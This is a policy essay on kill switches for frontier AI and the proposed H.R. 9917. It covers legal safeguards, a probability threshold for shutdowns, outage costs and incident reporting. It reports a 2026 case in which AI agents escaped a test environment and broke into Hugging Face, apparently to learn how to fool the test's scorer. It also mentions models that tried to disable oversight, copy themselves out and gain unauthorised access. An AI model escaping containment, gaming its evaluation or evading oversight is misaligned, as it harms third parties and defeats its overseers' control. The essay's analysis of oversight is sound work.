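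Copying this arrangement would fix two of the bill's largest faults. A small panel with security clearances could examine secret evidence that the company can't see, and the order could be suspended, rather than confirmed, if the panel hasn't ruled after five days. But a dangerous model might then come back online merely because the panel was late. Congress could instead require the panel to rule on time and send any undecided case straight to a judge.

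Temporary restraining orders offer a model for shutdown orders that expire automatically. A federal judge who issues one without hearing the other side must set an end date no more than 14 days away. The judge may extend the order for good cause, generally once and for the same length of time, unless the other side agrees to more. The person under the order can also, with two days' notice, ask the judge to end it. For an AI shutdown, an initial limit of a few days might be enough to investigate, and each renewal could require fresh evidence that the danger remained.

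An expiry date does little to limit a shutdown order if officials can easily renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Officials may likewise sign the same shutdown order again, so an outside panel should approve any renewal. An order could also expire while a real danger remains, so the law should require officials to begin their review well before the deadline.

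Compensation is harder to get, and a company could prove that a shutdown was unjustified and still recover nothing. A private party that wants a restraining order usually has to provide security, which the court can use to pay the other side if the order proves wrongful, but the federal government is exempt. Someone harmed by an official's bad decision could try to sue for damages, but the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims based on discretionary decisions, even if the official abused that discretion.

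Paying developers for every mistaken order could make officials too cautious, and taxpayers might object to compensating some of the world's richest companies. Customers have a better claim, because they had no part in the dispute and little chance to prevent it. Congress could create a fund for direct losses at clinics and small businesses, and pay for it from general taxation so that the department wouldn't be discouraged from acting in a real emergency by the effect on its own budget. Proving those losses would still take time, and the money would come too late to help a clinic during the outage.

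Penalties for bad faith would have to distinguish lies from mistakes. Anyone who knowingly gives federal officials false information about a material fact can already be prosecuted. That covers a competitor who invents an attack, but it is much less useful against one who merely exaggerates. H.R. 9917 provides fines for companies that disobey but no penalty for a secretary who orders a shutdown out of spite. Congress could require the secretary to sign a sworn statement of the evidence and of the narrower measures considered. This would force a dishonest official to lie under oath without punishing an honest one for being wrong.

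## Do safeguards against misuse make a kill switch too slow?

Some safeguards slow a kill switch, but usually by minutes or hours. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the best-documented AI emergency so far, OpenAI took more than a week to realise what its agents were doing, and an extra approval would have added little to the delay. Whether a delay is acceptable depends on how likely the emergency is, how fast the damage grows and how much harm a mistaken shutdown would do.

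### A rule for when to act

Let p be the probability that an emergency is real, C the cost of a wrongful shutdown, and L the loss that a shutdown avoids if the emergency is real. Shutting down wastes C if nothing is wrong, so its average cost is (1 − p)C. Leaving the system on costs pL on average. Shutting down is therefore the cheaper choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

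p > C / (C + L)

If withdrawing a model from everyone by mistake costs $100 million, and stopping a real emergency avoids $10 billion of damage, the operator should act once the probability of an emergency passes about 1%. Suspending a few accounts by mistake might cost only $1 million, which would lower the threshold to about 0.01% if the suspension would avoid as much damage.

| Cost of a wrongful stop | Loss avoided if the emergency is real | Act above |
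|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
| $1 million | $10 billion | 0.01% |
| $1 million | $1 billion | 0.1% |
| $100 million | $100 million | 50% |

The last row uses the smallest economic loss that would count as an incident under H.R. 9917's damage test. For an emergency of that size, a full withdrawal would be justified only if there were at least a 50% chance that it was real.

About 0.1% of the alarms from the detector in the earlier example were correct. On these figures, a single alarm justifies suspending accounts but not withdrawing the model. If a second, independent detector also raises an alarm, the probability of a real threat rises to about 50%, far above the 1% needed to justify fully withdrawing a model that might do $10 billion of damage.

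The same reasoning shows when to check before stopping the model. Suppose a check would settle whether the emergency is real, but a real emergency would do D worth of damage in the meantime. Checking first is better if p, the probability that the emergency is real, is below C / (C + D), where C is the cost of a mistaken shutdown. At even odds, that means D must be smaller than C. If $10 billion of damage builds up evenly over four days, a half-hour check allows about $52 million of it, which is less than the $100 million cost of a mistaken shutdown. If the same damage builds up over two hours, a half-hour check allows $2.5 billion, so the operator should stop the model first and investigate afterwards.

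### What the rule leaves out

An operator who always shut the system down at exactly a 1% chance that the shutdown was justified would be wrong 99 times in 100. The 99 mistakes would cost $9.9 billion, about as much as the $10 billion saved by the one justified shutdown. In practice, the operator would never reach 100 shutdowns, because customers would leave and staff would stop believing the alarm, perhaps just before the real emergency.

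The rule also treats p as fixed, though a hoaxer can raise it with false evidence. If a developer withdraws its model whenever an attack looks 1% likely, that evidence needs to be only slightly convincing. A low threshold is much safer for a narrow measure, because the hoaxer gains less by triggering it.

Irreversible harm is difficult to quantify. If the harm, L, has no limit, the threshold falls to zero and the rule leads to a shutdown for every alarm, however weak. A more useful principle is to prefer the choice that people can reverse once they know more. That usually means stopping the system, but not if a patient may die during the outage.

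The formula can include deaths by giving them a dollar value. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so ten deaths come to roughly the same amount as the bill's damage test. But the total doesn't account for who bears the harm, and the patients who lose a hospital's referral system may not be the people the shutdown protects.

### What a wrongful shutdown might cost

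Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the losses caused by withdrawing a major AI model, including the withdrawal in June 2026. Failures of other widely used software give a rough idea of how large such losses could be.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated that the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. It based that figure on a model of the companies' exposure rather than on reported losses. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million, including lost revenue and payments to stranded passengers. Delta later sued CrowdStrike, so its figure may be high.

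Estimates for cloud outages are smaller. The risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated that Amazon's four-hour S3 outage in 2017 cost S&P 500 companies about $150 million. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Virginia region disrupted online services for much of a day, and CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. That range is wide, and it excludes uninsured losses.

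A short outage of a very widely used service could therefore plausibly cost $100 million, and possibly billions. The CrowdStrike outage may be a poor guide to AI, because staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, while a developer can restore a hosted model centrally. However, a wrongful shutdown can last much longer than a technical fault, as when Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks.

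A shutdown will probably do more harm as more organisations depend on AI. According to NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told AFP that cutting off computing power would also halt legitimate uses. He called the costs and drawbacks "enormous" but gave no figure. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that customers can reduce their own losses by keeping a backup system that switches immediately to another model.

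Security teams might lose the most from a shutdown, because they may need AI during the emergency that prompts it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff first tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on their own servers and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. A defender who relied on a hosted model and had no substitute ready would lose that time saving if officials ordered the model offline.

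### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. About 700 agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, examined the agents' records and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

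OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates:

| Date | Detection and containment |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning inside the research network; on-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
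| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and stops the hacking tests |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
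| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same model family, which it had missed |

Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI learned of its own part a week later.

The agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers more than three days after they reached the internet, and ran their own commands there another eleven and a half hours later. If OpenAI had noticed the escape promptly, it could have spent an hour collecting approvals and still prevented the break-in. But the agents posted login credentials to a shared message board within 26 minutes of getting the first secrets, so a half-hour check that started with that first leak would have ended too late to stop the credentials from spreading.

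The decision on 27 June was the clearest missed opportunity to stop the test. Stopping would have delayed some research, so C was small and even a slight chance of serious trouble could have justified it. Staff expect agents in a hacking test to do suspicious things, so the mistake is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident, and the monitoring may not work as well on a different one.

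The response was slow as well as the detection. After stopping the hacking tests, OpenAI took five days to stop all work on the research model. It then found a version it had overlooked, and a fast stop command doesn't help with copies that nobody has listed.

### Would a government power do more good than harm?

Supporters of H.R. 9917 argue that a shutdown may come too late to undo the harm, and that no law now guarantees that companies can stop their systems. In the bill's announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) calls the summer's incidents "warning shots".

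Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, expects the power to do more harm than good. He says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyberattack, and the measure is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. Because American law wouldn't reach Chinese systems, he thinks the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage.

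The power to order a shutdown could be worth having even if officials misused it as often as Thierer expects. Ten wrongful shutdowns at $100 million each would cost $1 billion, and a single order that prevented $10 billion of damage would outweigh that. The June order, which rested on weak public evidence, supports his concern, but one case can't show how often officials would misuse the power.

His doubt about speed is harder to answer. A developer that knows its model is causing a disaster will usually stop it, so L should include only the damage that a government order would prevent and the developer wouldn't. In July, an order would probably have prevented no damage, at least to Hugging Face, because nobody knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack until a week after it ended. An order would prevent more damage if a developer knew of the danger and refused to act, or if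 officials had intelligence that the developer lacked.

A duty to maintain a working stop is easier to defend than a power to order one, because a working stop helps whoever makes the decision. In August OpenAI was still developing tools to find and halt tests across the whole company. Many of its customers are no better prepared. Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro. A legal minimum would require these organisations to improve, though it may also tempt the best companies to relax, as Thierer fears.

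### Disclosure and blame

Companies might disclose less if disclosure could lead to a shutdown. There is no direct evidence of this yet, but the incentive is clear. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, and Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later. OpenAI later declined to give two Democrats in Congress the logs they had requested, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). One of them, Casar, complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI also hadn't explained what happened to the credentials and data its models took. The company may have had other reasons for withholding these details, such as security or the risk of lawsuits.

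The greater danger may be that companies stop looking for incidents. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. If every such discovery could take a product offline, a company would have a reason to review its records less thoroughly.

Congress could make reporting compulsory. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Moran introduced separately, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. These reports could arrive too late for an emergency stop, but they would help officials learn from failures. Europe already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web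 says it is unclear whether this rule covers the July attack, because OpenAI says the main model involved was never on the market.

Compulsory reporting still can't make a company search hard for problems. American aviation offers a better incentive, because pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. An AI law could similarly bar officials from ordering a shutdown solely because a company has reported a problem that it has already contained. The company would have to show that the containment worked, because otherwise the protection would encourage companies to report dangers without fixing them.

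An employee's threshold for using the kill switch can differ from the company's. Suppose the company is best served by a shutdown whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 1%. An engineer who expects the same reprimand for a false alarm as for a missed emergency has a personal threshold of 50%. That threshold may be even higher in practice, because one person is clearly to blame for a wrongful shutdown, while several people can share the blame for failing to act.

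Promising not to punish honest false alarms would bring the two thresholds closer together. A default rule, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule, also helps because responders don't have to defend a pause as a personal judgement. The company is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond. This would remove one cause of delay, but it would also let an alarm nobody has examined stop the work.

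### Small steps at once, large steps together

A graduated response, which requires one approver for narrow measures and several for broad ones, is a compromise between speed and caution. The decision rule supports this approach because a narrow measure has a low C and can be justified by weak evidence, while a broad one needs stronger evidence, which takes time to collect.

A rapid review after a broad stop can protect against misuse without slowing the response, and can even make it reasonable to act earlier. If the review would end a mistaken shutdown within hours and cut its cost from $100 million to $10 million, the probability of a $10 billion emergency needed to justify a stop falls from about 1% to 0.1%.

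Requiring several approvals can prevent a needed stop from happening in time. In the earlier 3-of-5 example, too few key-holders were available in 5.8% of emergencies. If each missed stop causes $10 billion of avoidable damage, the average loss is $580 million per emergency. That is less than the loss with a single key-holder, who was unreachable 20% of the time, and a developer could reduce it further by adding key-holders in other time zones.

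The compromise would not have guaranteed a better result on 27 June, because giving one person permission to act doesn't help if that person misreads the evidence. The measure needed that day was narrow and would have caused little disruption, but the on-call staff judged it unnecessary.

Requiring staff to try the smallest step first also fails when a narrow measure can't contain the danger, because the delay gives the agent time to move. Papernot told AFP that to stop a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, defenders would have to interrupt every copy at the same time. Blocking a model may not be enough either, because the software directing an agent can switch to another company's model when its first one stops responding, as the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised that emergency controls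 may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the systems running their models, Gulf News reports.

Nguyen says that the only guaranteed kill switch would be to shut down the whole internet. Hardly anyone would use it, because it would stop hospitals, payments and emergency calls. Under the decision rule, C might easily equal or exceed L, so officials would need to be more than 50% sure of the emergency before acting. They would also need to be sure that the shutdown would work.

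Suspending one account is a small step for a developer with thousands of customers, but if the account belongs to a hospital, the hospital loses the entire service. Critical services should therefore have a separate rule. One person could also cause a broad shutdown without approval by suspending a thousand accounts one at a time, so the limit on what a person can do without approval should apply to the total effect of their recent actions.

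For emergencies that require an immediate, broad shutdown, a developer could let one person switch everything off provisionally and require others to confirm the decision within an hour. If a full day's outage costs $100 million, an hour costs about $4 million, and the threshold for a $10 billion emergency falls to about 0.04%. The real cost would be higher if the service took several hours to restart. A single stolen login could also take every customer offline. The developer would have to decide whether the system restarts automatically if nobody confirms in time, which could put a dangerous model back in service, or stays off, which would prolong a mistaken shutdown until someone reviewed it.
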